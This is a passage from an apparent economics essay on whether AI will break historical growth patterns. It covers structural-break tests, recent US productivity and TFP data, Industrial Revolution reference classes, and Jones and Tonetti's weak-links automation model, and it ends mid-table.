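The test assumes that each year's deviation from the average is independent of the next year's, that the scatter is equally wide before and after the chosen date, and that the user didn't choose the date by looking for the biggest jump. In *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, a guide for economists, Boldea and Hall (2025) warn that even when the date was chosen for good reasons, a significant result may reflect a change at some other time. For example, a test of November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, could give a positive result because of a change the pandemic caused in 2020.

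Economists who don't know the date of a break can calculate *F* for every possible date and keep the largest value. The largest of many values is often high by luck, so the threshold has to rise, from about 3.8 to a little under 9 for a change in the average of a long series. In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out the theory for a single break at an unknown date.

A long series may contain several breaks. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published the usual method for finding them in 1998. An economist first tests whether there is any break. If there is, she tests one break against two, then two against three, and stops when an extra break no longer improves the fit by more than chance would, or when she reaches the customary maximum of five. Each test could raise a false alarm, so Boldea and Hall suggest allowing a 1 percent error rate in each of the five, which keeps the rate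 for the whole procedure to 5 percent at most.

The standard thresholds for these tests assume that the data are about equally volatile throughout, apart from any break. This assumption fits American growth poorly, because growth became steadier after 1984 and perhaps more erratic again in the 2008 financial crisis. Boldea and Hall recommend building the threshold from the data instead. The economist fits a model with no break, randomly flips the sign of the part of each year's growth that the model leaves unexplained, and adds it back. This produces an artificial history with realistic volatility and no break. She repeats the process 400 or 1,000 times and records the largest *F* each time. If the largest *F* from the real data exceeds 95 percent of the artificial ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

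These tests don't help much with recent breaks. A test needs enough years on both sides of a date, because giving a few good quarters their own average will nearly always improve the fit. The usual rule is that every stretch between breaks must contain at least 15 percent of the data. American quarterly productivity figures start in 1947, so in a series that runs to 2026, the latest break a test could find would have started in 2015. A break at the start of 2023 could not be tested for until about 2036. An economist can avoid the wait by starting the series in 2005, but then has few years to compare.

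### How long a break stays hidden

To estimate how long it takes to detect a break, suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, each year is independent, and economists know the old average and the date of the possible break. After *n* years, the estimated new average has a standard error of 1.5/√*n* points.

For a result that luck would produce less than 5 percent of the time, the measured rise has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. But a true rise of exactly 1.96 standard errors would clear that bar only half the time, since the estimate is as likely to fall below the truth as above it. To clear it four times in five, the true rise has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Solving for *n* gives

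years needed = 2.8² × (1.5 / rise)² = 7.84 × (1.5 / rise)².

A 1-point rise takes about 18 years. The formula gives these waits for rises of other sizes:

| Rise in annual growth | Comparable figure | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | Acemoglu's forecast for AI | 3,600 |
| 0.38 points | Steam at its peak | 122 |
| 0.72 points | Central estimate from steam, electricity and computing | 34 |
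| 1 point | American labour productivity since 2023 | 18 |
| 1.79 points | Computing, 1996–2001 | 6 |
| 10 points | Early stages of explosive growth | under 1 |

A test for a break in Britain's growth figures could not have detected steam's effect while steam was important. Crafts could estimate its contribution only because he measured engines and railways directly. So a test that finds no break is weak evidence that a technology is having no effect.

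More realistic assumptions mostly make the wait longer. Economists also have to estimate the old average. With forty years of earlier data, this lengthens the wait to detect a 1-point rise from 18 years to 32. With only the eighteen years from 2005 to 2022, the wait is almost 900 years, because the uncertainty in the old average alone is nearly as much as the test can tolerate. The wait is longer still if economists don't know when the change happened and have to search for the date. But if the yearly scatter were 1 point instead of 1.5, the original 18 years would fall to 8.

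A 10-point rise in growth would be obvious without a statistical test, because a single year at that pace would be nearly seven standard deviations above the old average. But it would be visible only after it had begun. An economy that will take off in 2035 and one that never will can have identical growth figures through 2034. Finding no change in today's data therefore gives almost no information about whether explosive growth is coming, the case in which a forecast based on past technologies would be most wrong.

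### American productivity since 2023

The United States is the obvious place to look, because its firms adopted AI early and its statistics are good. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, one of the regional branches of America's central bank, compares recent growth with two earlier periods:

| Annual growth | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
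|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| TFP | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Growth in output per hour has risen by one percentage point. With the assumptions above, three and a half years of data give a standard error of 0.8 points, so the rise is 1.25 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a rise or fall at least that large about one time in five. This doesn't show that nothing changed, because the test would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a lasting 1-point rise that began in 2023.

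Recent productivity growth has been strong but erratic. Output per hour outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026), meaning it would grow by that much in a year if the quarter's pace continued. The rate was 2.1 percent in the second quarter, and Fleming's *Q1 2026* reports 0.8 percent for the first. Over the year to the third quarter, growth was 2.4 percent, almost exactly the average pace since 2023, so the strong quarter doesn't add a new acceleration to the one economists were already debating.

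Statisticians also keep revising the figures. Five weeks earlier, they had put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.6 percent. *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, a trade-press account of the official release in Used Car News, reported 2.8 percent growth for the last quarter of 2025, but the estimate was down to 1.6 percent by late May. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of hours worked in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025. Its output estimates stayed the same, so measured productivity rose, and estimated growth over the current business cycle went from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. A revision to one quarter's growth changes the average for the year by about a fourth as much, so revisions matter much less for a decade-long trend than for judging a break from the latest release.

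### What the TFP series adds

Extra equipment raises output per hour but not TFP. Ordinary TFP figures do rise when staff skip breaks during a busy month, so economists also adjust them for utilisation, meaning how hard people work and how many hours a week the equipment runs.

Li finds that extra investment and higher utilisation contributed 1.3 points a year to growth in output per hour since the start of 2023, almost twice as much as in 2005–22. TFP adjusted for utilisation grew only 0.2 points faster than before. By the formula above, a 0.2-point rise would take over 400 years to detect if the yearly scatter is similar.

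The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, a data series, shows how much depends on the adjustment:

| Annualised growth | TFP | Utilisation | TFP adjusted for utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 3.52% | 1.16% | 2.35% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.02% | 0.72% | 0.30% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.18% | 2.32% | −2.13% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | −0.34% | 1.85% | −2.19% |

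TFP grew by 1.1 percent over these four quarters, but utilisation grew by about 1.5 percent, so adjusted TFP fell by 0.42 percent. If AI were already making the whole economy much more efficient, we would expect adjusted TFP to be rising. However, economists can't observe utilisation directly and must infer it from other data, so any error in that estimate carries over to adjusted TFP. A fall over four quarters also fits the productivity J-curve, since firms that are reorganising record the costs now and the benefits later.

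The adjusted figure is also not comparable with some of the historical numbers. Crafts's estimates for steam and computing include the extra machines that workers received as well as TFP. If American firms are buying servers because of AI, Crafts's method would count some of the investment that Li subtracts as part of AI's contribution. On that accounting, the recent pickup looks more like the computing wave than it does in the TFP series alone, though the investment could still turn out to be a mistake.

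### Who sees a break

Several economists have used a regime-switching model, which doesn't require picking a date when the pattern changed. It treats the economy as alternating between a high-growth and a low-growth state, uses past data to estimate the growth rate in each state and how often the economy switches, and calculates the probability that the economy is now in the high-growth state. Because each state lasts for years, one quarter of high growth raises that probability only somewhat.

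The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applies this method to data through the end of 2025. The probability that the economy was in the high-growth state was 57 percent based on output per hour and 21 percent based on adjusted TFP. Adjusted TFP then fell for two quarters, which has probably lowered the second figure, while the strong third quarter of 2026 has probably raised the first.

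Results from similar models also disagree. Cline, Kahn and Rich (2025), in *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?*, found tentative support for a higher trend beginning at the end of 2019. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, using an approach that Kahn and Rich had developed, put the probability of a higher trend at 25 percent for the first quarter of 2026. The bank's president, Musalem (2026), in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of …*, called the evidence inconclusive but described himself as an optimist about AI.

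The 1990s give the San Francisco economists some reason for optimism. They reran their model on data ending in 1997, about two years into what is now recognised as a boom. Much as today, the probabilities were rising but unclear, and output per hour was more encouraging than TFP. The rerun used today's revised figures, so the results would have been even less clear at the time.

This is a fair argument that mixed signals don't rule out a boom, but a weaker argument that one is coming. The 1990s are a single case, chosen because the boom did arrive. American output per hour also jumped in 2009 and 2010, when firms cut staff in a recession, and then grew slowly for years. To judge how well mixed signals predict a boom, a forecaster would need to count how often no boom followed them.

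Other observers are more confident. Capital Economics, a consultancy, read the surge in the third quarter of 2025 as a sign of lasting benefits from AI beyond the spending on data centres. Fleming described a productivity revival after growth of 2.9 percent over the year to early 2026. The evidence for the pickup itself, which has lasted more than three years, is stronger than the evidence that AI caused it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve Board staff, concludes that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far.

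Comparing industries should help, because it offers many series instead of one. Boldea and Hall note that economists can pin down the date of a break with this kind of data, but generally can't with a single series, however long it gets. The results so far are mixed. Productivity in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But Li finds that of the four sectors that use AI most (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services added more to national growth in 2024–25 than before the pandemic. A small sector can improve quickly and still change the national figure very little.

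*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that this explains little of the national pickup in growth, most of which comes from a handful of industries. This is roughly what we would expect if AI has started to raise productivity in a few industries.

In *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum*, Daly (2026), who heads the San Francisco Fed, showed a century of productivity growth as ten-year averages, in which electrification produced a large, long rise and the internet a smaller one. She said AI's effect did not look as large as electrification's, but a ten-year average could hardly show an effect that large yet. If growth rises by 1 percentage point and stays there, the average will have risen by only 0.3 points after three years.

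A high probability of being in the high state of a regime-switching model would not by itself show that the old pattern has ended. The high state is an average of past booms, so the probability would rise if the economy were repeating something like the 1990s, which a forecaster who relies on past technologies would expect anyway. It would also rise in a boom of a kind that has never happened. To tell the two apart, we would have to look at the size of the rise in growth, or at whether it came sooner after the technology than past adoption lags would predict.

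### Forecasting when a break may have happened

Forecasters can't wait eighteen years for a test result, but econometricians have developed ways to forecast through breaks without first proving that one occurred. Michael Clements and David Hendry's *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999) traces most large forecast failures to shifts in the average level or growth rate of a series. Changes in how variables respond to each other, which were Lucas's concern, do less damage unless they also shift an average.

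Their remedy is to adapt quickly, for example by adding the latest forecast error to the next forecast. If a model predicted 1.5 percent growth and the economy grew by 3 percent, the forecaster adds 1.5 points to next year's forecast. After a lasting shift, the forecast catches up within a year, even if no one knows why growth changed.

Adapting quickly also means chasing noise. With a yearly scatter of 1.5 points, here is the typical error in next year's forecast when a break has already happened:

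| Method | After a 1-point break | After a 10-point break |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old average | 1.8 points | 10.1 points |
| Add last year's error | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Add the average error of the last three years | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |

Adding last year's error to the forecast helps only if the break is bigger than the yearly scatter. For a 1-point break, making no correction is slightly more accurate. The three-year version is more accurate than either, but it takes three years to adapt fully. The one-year correction suits someone worried about an extreme break, because it adds 0.3 points of error if the break is small and removes 8 if it is large. These results apply only to next year's forecast. None of the corrections can improve a 2040 forecast made in 2026 if the break comes in 2035.

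M. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann, in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2007), studied how much data from before a break a forecaster should keep. Older data can bias the forecast, but discarding all of them may leave too few observations for a reliable estimate. Suppose growth rose by 1 percentage point four years ago. A forecaster who estimates the new average from those four years alone will typically be off by 0.75 points. Including the two years before the break reduces the typical error to 0.70, but including the eighteen years before it raises the error to 0.88.

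For a 3-point break, including even two old years raises the error from 0.75 to about 1.2. The larger the break, the less old data helps. In practice the forecaster knows neither the size nor the date of the break, and Pesaran and Timmermann suggest comparing how well forecasts based on different stretches of data would have performed, or averaging several of those forecasts. Old data can improve a forecast even after conditions have changed, if they have not changed much. For AI, this is a reason to doubt both of the most common positions, that history is the only guide and that it is irrelevant.

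Both methods deal with breaks that have already happened. Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (2006), also allow for future breaks. They treat past breaks as draws from a common distribution, in effect a reference class. They use these to estimate how often breaks occur and how large they are, and build the chance of new ones into the forecast. On American Treasury bill rates, this gave better forecasts than a range of alternatives.

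Economists usually date three breaks in American productivity growth since 1947: a slowdown around 1973, a pickup in the mid-1990s and another slowdown around 2005. Three breaks in about 75 years give a crude base rate of 4 percent a year, or a one-in-three chance of at least one break in the next decade. The slowdown around 2005 cut annual growth in output per hour by 1.8 percentage points. A forecast for 2036 should therefore allow a substantial chance that growth moves by a point or two in either direction, regardless of AI's effects.

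Three breaks are too few to say much about the size of such breaks, and none was close to 10 points. A forecaster can still calculate a probability of explosive growth from this class, but the result will depend almost entirely on the shape of the curve she assumes for rare events. The largest changes in economic growth happened long before 1947.

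## Can earlier breaks, such as the Industrial Revolution, serve as the reference class?

The Industrial Revolution shows that growth rates can change after holding steady for centuries. It is much weaker evidence of how likely another such change is, or how large it would be. Forecasters who treat it as a precedent for AI get answers ranging from growth of about 3 percent a year to a world economy that doubles every few weeks. They disagree about what counts as a break, how far to trust figures for ancient populations, and how to measure an acceleration.

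According to Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, world output once took about 100,000 years to double and now takes about 35. Yet output per person in the United States has grown by a steady 2 percent a year for the past 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Halperin thinks a forecast of future growth depends mainly on which of these two records the forecaster anchors to. Steam, electricity and computing mostly belong to the steady period, so a forecaster who uses them as the reference class is largely anchoring to steady growth.

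### Growth as a series of modes

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* divides history into a phase before agriculture, a farming phase that began about 10,000 years ago, and an industrial phase that began about 200 years ago. Growth may have accelerated continuously through all three, or each phase may be a separate "growth mode" with its own typical speed, in which case another mode might emerge.

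*Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, builds a model on the second idea. Within each mode, the economy doubles at regular intervals. The table uses round figures from a 2008 article by Hanson, and its last row simply repeats the two earlier speed-ups.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | |
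| Farming | 900 years | about 280 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |
| Next mode, if the pattern repeats | three weeks to three months | 60 to 280 times |

Even at the slow end, the economy would grow sixteenfold in a year. Hanson also noticed that output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode before the next one took over. World output has grown about a hundredfold since 1820, so if the pattern holds, the industrial mode would end within a few more doublings. He wrote in 2000 that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

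A new growth mode can go unnoticed for a long time because it starts small. If farming makes up 99 percent of an economy and doubles every 900 years, while industry makes up 1 percent and doubles every 15, the economy grows about 0.1 percent a year. After a century the two parts are about equal in size, and total growth has reached 2.3 percent, though neither part's growth rate has changed.

AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run effects of AI, points out that someone who thinks growth comes in distinct modes should expect slower growth while the current mode lasts than someone who thinks growth accelerates continuously. The two views differ more about the near future than about whether much faster growth is possible.

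### Growth that rises with the size of the economy

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a continuous version in 1993. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea at once without using it up. For most of history, better techniques fed more people, who then had still more ideas. Writing *P* for the population, which before modern times was roughly proportional to output, the model is

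growth rate = *a* × *Pᵇ*.

If *b* is 0, the growth rate never changes, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *b* is 1, as in Kremer's version, the growth rate doubles whenever the population does. For any *b* above 0, solving the equation gives a date at which *P* becomes infinite:

time left = 1 / (*b* × current growth rate).

With *b* = 0.5 and growth starting at 1 percent a year, the first doubling takes 59 years, the second 41 and the third 29. Each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 200 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also gets 200 years from estimates of past world output, which imply a *b* between 0.5 and 0.75.

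In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and predicted, apparently tongue in cheek, that it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. When that day came, a little over eight billion people were alive. The population growth rate had peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved.

David Roodman revived the approach in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He fitted a model to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and included random shocks, so that simulated histories could contain plagues and depressions as the real one did. He then ran 10,000 simulations forward from 2019. The median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Under the fitted model, the chance that output would never become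 infinite was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output. He explains the mathematics with an economy that starts with one unit each of technology and of everything else, and produces one unit of output. Each generation, it invests its whole output in every input. Both inputs grow from 1 to 2, then 6, then 42, and output, their product, grows from 1 to 4, 36 and 1,764. Growth gets faster each generation, but output stays finite because it grows in steps. It would become infinite only if the steps became infinitely short, and Roodman points out that real inventions take time to adopt. In this picture, the length of a step depends on how fast firms and governments can put new ideas to use. If technology shortened the steps, growth would speed up even if the rest of the model stayed the same.

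Roodman also tested how well his model predicts each stage of history from the stages before it. He fitted it to the data up to 1700, simulated the next 120 years many times, and found that actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, while the four readings since 1990 all fell at low percentiles. If the model were correct, the percentiles would be spread evenly. Instead, it predicted too little growth during the Industrial Revolution and too much during the recent slowdown.

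Roodman's trend line towards 2047 greatly overpredicts recent growth. It reaches $500 trillion ten years before that date and $30.7 quadrillion one year before it, which implies a *b* of about 0.56. By the formula above, world output should have been growing by about 2 percent a year in 1960, 6.4 percent in 2019 and 8.5 percent in 2026. Output actually doubled over the 19 years to 2019, which is 3.7 percent a year, and AI Impacts finds that growth has slowed over the past half-century.

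Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy suggests that growth stopped accelerating because families in richer countries began to have fewer children in the late nineteenth century. Higher output then no longer produced more workers, and machines and ideas alone did not give increasing returns. Projecting the older pattern forward therefore requires a reason to think this feedback will return, which is why some models of AI-driven growth have AI systems take the place of the missing workers.

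### How good are the ancient data?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, examined the data behind these models in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He reports that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When Garfinkel fitted Kremer's equation to the data up to 1700, he got values of *b* between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes 0, which means steady exponential growth, and excludes Kremer's value of 1. He gives even this result little weight because the data are so poor.

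Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated the findings with Garfinkel, showed that the evidence of accelerating growth depends heavily on the estimated population in AD 1. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the 10,000 years before AD 1 would have multiplied it 13,000-fold. Starting from about 4 million people, it would have reached 52 billion by AD 1, so growth must have been slower before then. But if historians have underestimated the population in AD 1, and it only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives hundredfold growth, or 400 million people. Historians usually estimate between 170 and 300 million for AD 1, so the evidence of an acceleration nearly disappears.

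Christiano agreed that the ancient data cannot settle the question. He thought people should therefore fall back on the simpler hypothesis, which for him was one rule with random shocks instead of three separate growth rates and two unexplained jumps. The better data since 1500 also show growth accelerating. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would look the same in those data. Part of the growth between 1500 and 1800 may have come from potatoes and maize reaching Europe and Asia from the Americas, which could happen only once.

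Garfinkel's alternative is that growth rose in a one-off transition because farming societies differed from industrial ones in many ways. Farming societies got their energy from plants and muscles, goods and news moved at the speed of wind and animals, few people could read, and research and development, like many modern financial, legal and political institutions, hardly existed. Christiano objected that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump harder to explain, since they would all have had to change together. Garfinkel thinks the causes were linked, and cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that growing trade raised English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal then made it worthwhile to invent machines that saved labour. Garfinkel concedes that such accounts still leave something unexplained.

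Garfinkel concludes that history gives less reason to expect an explosion than many people suppose, and Christiano that it supports only "maybe, maybe not". These conclusions are closer than the long argument suggests. It is probably safer to read the British evidence as a one-off transition, because Roodman's own test shows the nineteenth century departing from the earlier trend. But another transition could follow, and one example is little help in predicting when.

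If institutions changed along with growth, the Industrial Revolution is a closer precedent for AI than the electric motor is, but historians disagree about whether institutions changed first. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that English productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by 2 percent a decade until 1800 and by 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. Growth therefore began almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the Crown and which many historians credit with making growth possible. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) treats the rise in north-west European incomes after 1700 as the continuation of a process that began in the fourteenth century.

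### Fifteenfold, or 2.8 percent?

People who forecast explosive growth often argue that sceptics would have been wrong before. In 1700, a prediction that the growth rate would rise more than tenfold would have sounded absurd but been correct. The economist Matt Clancy tested this argument in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (July 2026). He reports that British output per person grew by about 0.07 percent a year between 1252 and 1652. By 1850 the rate had settled at about 1.02 percent, roughly fifteen times as high, and it stayed there until 1913. If an economy growing by 2 percent a year sped up by the same factor, it would grow by about 30 percent a year.

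Clancy thinks this comparison is misleading. Years with growth at ten times the long-run average were fairly common at the start of the Industrial Revolution but are much rarer today. He therefore measures the British acceleration in standard deviations of annual growth. By that measure, an equally large acceleration today would raise growth in frontier economies to about 2.8 percent a year.

Two hypothetical economies show why the yardsticks give different results. The first grows by 0.1 percent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points because harvests and epidemics make growth vary. The second grows by 2 percent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. In the first economy, growth reaches at least ten times the average, or 1 percent, in about four years out of ten. In the second, ten times the average is 20 percent, which is nine standard deviations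 above the average and would practically never happen.

If the first economy's average rises fifteenfold, to 1.5 percent, it gains 1.4 percentage points, or 0.35 standard deviations. A rise of 0.35 standard deviations would take the second economy's average from 2 to 2.7 percent, while a fifteenfold rise would take it to 30 percent.

The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the early growth rate, because it divides by a number close to zero. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, puts growth per person at 0.13 percent a year for 1086–1700 and 0.48 percent for 1700–1870, less than a fourfold rise. Replacing Clancy's 0.07 with 0.13 and keeping his 1.02 nearly halves the ratio, from 15 to 8, but lowers the rise only from 0.95 to 0.89 percentage points. In the productivity estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues, growth starts from zero, so the ratio is undefined.

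Adding Britain's 0.95 points to 2 percent gives about 3 percent, close to Clancy's result. By this measure, the Industrial Revolution looks similar to the class of steam, electricity and computing, whose central estimate was 0.72 points a year. A rise from 2 to 2.8 percent would take about 28 years to confirm, according to the formula for detecting a break.

A ratio is the right measure if growth feeds on itself, as it does in Hanson's and Kremer's models. In these models, output funds new ideas and ideas raise output, so anything that makes this loop run fifteen times faster multiplies the growth rate by fifteen, whatever the starting rate. Applying the historical ratio to AI therefore assumes that AI would speed up the whole loop, which the ratio can't show.

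Clancy's yardstick is better suited to a different question, which is how surprised people should be. It addresses the claim that today's sceptics resemble those of 1700. On his figures they don't, because people in 1700 had already seen something like the later growth rates in ordinary good years, while no recent year in a frontier economy has come close to 20 or 30 percent growth. But yearly swings in farming came largely from weather and disease, and it isn't obvious why they should limit how far a new technology can raise average growth.

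Broadberry offers one possible reason, arguing that the most important change in Britain was that its economy shrank less often. An economy that grows by 3 percent in half of all years and shrinks by 2.9 percent in the other half averages 0.05 percent growth. If it shrinks in only a third of years, it averages 1.03 percent, about twenty times as much, even though it grows no faster in good years. A country that already grows by 2 percent a year and seldom shrinks has little left to gain from shrinking less often. If British growth rose this way, the large ratio reflects a source of growth that rich countries have mostly used up.

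*Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests finding the mechanism behind the earlier acceleration and asking how strongly it operates now. It compares the shift away from land during the Industrial Revolution with a possible shift away from human labour today. Bouscasse and colleagues also find that much of the faster output growth came from land becoming less important in production. A simple model shows how. If population grows until income per person is back where it started, then

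output growth = productivity growth / land's share of production.

If productivity grows by 0.2 percent a year and land accounts for half of production, output grows by 0.4 percent a year. If land's share falls to a quarter, output grows by 0.8 percent, even though the rate of invention hasn't improved. A forecast for AI along these lines would be mainly an inside view, because it would depend on how far machines can replace workers and would use the Industrial Revolution only as evidence that the mechanism can work.

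### What a class of two or three cases can support

Hanson's two speed-ups are enough to calculate a range for the next one, but the range is very wide. Their geometric mean is about 130, and the method that gave the range for steam, electricity and computing gives an 80 percent interval from about 2 to 7,700. Starting from a 15-year doubling time, the next mode would double the economy every 7 years at the low end and every 17 hours at the high end.

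Hanson's reference class, like the one made up of steam, electricity and computing, includes only changes that turned out to be large. It leaves out the centuries without a large change and the break in the other direction, when the long acceleration ended.

Estimating how often such breaks occur requires counting the occasions on which one could have happened. Roodman's series covers 120 centuries, starting near the beginning of farming, and contains one later change of mode, the Industrial Revolution. By Laplace's law, the chance of success on the next trial after one success in *n* trials is 2/(*n* + 2). If each century counts as one trial, the chance of a new mode in the next century would be 2/122, or about 1.6 percent.

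Christiano prefers to count doublings of output, arguing that the time before growth accelerates tends to be a small multiple of the current doubling time. World output has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BCE, which puts the chance of a new mode during the next doubling at 2/17, or 12 percent. The chance of at least one new mode in the coming century is then about 30 percent if output doubles every 35 years (three doublings), or 43 percent if it doubles every 20 years (five doublings).

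The same event therefore gives 1.6 percent or roughly twenty times as much. Doublings are the better unit if economic activity produces the inventions that end a mode, since a century now contains far more of that activity than a century of the Bronze Age did. Centuries are better if the obstacle doesn't speed up with output, such as the time people take to replace laws and customs. The British acceleration took about two hundred years from 1652, so anyone who uses its fifteenfold rise to forecast the 2030s has to explain why the next acceleration would be so much quicker.

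## Why might the old pattern hold even for very capable AI?

Economic growth could roughly follow the old pattern even if AI keeps improving quickly. An economy's output depends heavily on the tasks that machines can't yet do, and firms and governments take time to reorganise however good their tools are. If either limit is strong enough, AI could outperform people at most kinds of work while growth rises by only a few percentage points.

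### If half of all tasks became free

Conversable Economist's blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones on the precedent of computing. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. Jones attributes this to weak links, where one poor component holds back a whole system. His usual example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

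Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built this idea into a model of the American economy. They assume that production requires a fixed list of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. How much a weak link matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0.5 and all tasks are equally important, the model reduces to

output = 1 / (average of 1/*q* across all tasks),

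where *q* is how much of a task gets done. The average speed of a journey follows the same rule. If a trip has two legs of equal length and each takes an hour, making one leg instantaneous halves the travel time and doubles the average speed. After that, only a faster second leg can help.

Suppose 100 workers each do one of 100 tasks, and *q* is 1 for every task. AI then makes 50 of the tasks free and unlimited, so 1/*q* falls to zero for those. If the 50 displaced workers stop working, the average of 1/*q* is 0.5 and output doubles. If they move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, each remaining task has two workers, the average falls to 0.25, and output quadruples.

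A doubling of output over 20 years adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth, and a quadrupling adds about 7. Such growth would be extraordinary for a rich country but far below 30 percent a year, even though half of all work has become free.

Jones and Tonetti think tasks are even harder to substitute than this and set σ at 0.3. Output then rises by only 35 percent if the displaced workers stop working, and to 2.7 times its old level if they move. For tasks of unequal importance, the gain when the displaced workers produce nothing else is

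new output / old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where *s* is the share of GDP that the free tasks used to cost. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. All the work that people do at computers costs about a third of GDP, and making it free would raise GDP by just under a fifth.

Those figures are for a case in which the former office workers stay idle. If all of them took up hands-on work and became as good at it as existing workers, the amount of hands-on labour would double, and the same model gives a gain of about 48 percent, or about 2 percentage points a year over 20 years.

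Some evidence supports the low σ. One survey puts the average estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.3, and in the model the elasticity between tasks can't be higher than that between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti also report that computers' share of the income of American businesses rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although a chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other tasks, businesses should have spent a growing share on it as it became cheaper. But these data mostly show what happens when machines get better at tasks they already do, and are weaker evidence about what happens when machines take over new ones.

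### How quickly would the remaining work have to go?

To estimate how fast machines have taken over tasks, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several industries and judge which of them machines were doing in each decade. Across American business, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti infer that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They estimate that if no more tasks had switched to machines after 1950, growth in American business's total factor productivity would have been 87 percent lower.

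These results depend heavily on a chatbot's judgement of how people worked seventy years ago. When Jones and Tonetti assumed that ChatGPT's estimated automation rate was twice the true one, the minimum gap between machines and people fell from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated future growth with a model in which research is also made up of tasks, so automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and reaches nearly 10 percent by 2040. Simulated income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always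 need people. They regard the two simulations as extremes. The faster one already looks too fast, since American output per hour has grown by about 2.5 percent a year since 2023.

In the long run, growth in this model depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (people's own improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / GDP growth.

For the whole economy this value is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3, or about 1, and for the computer industry it is about 2. Growth eventually explodes if the value is above 1. The more exact figure for the whole economy is 0.95, at which growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year. So even the simulation that continues historical trends leads to extremely fast growth, but weak links slow the approach so much that growth would reach that rate only in the very distant future.

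How slow depends mainly on how quickly AI takes over the work that people still do. With σ at 0.3, freeing half of the remaining human tasks raises output to about 2.7 times its old level if the displaced workers move to the rest. The annual growth this gives depends on how many years it takes:

| Years to free half of the remaining human tasks | Growth in output per person |
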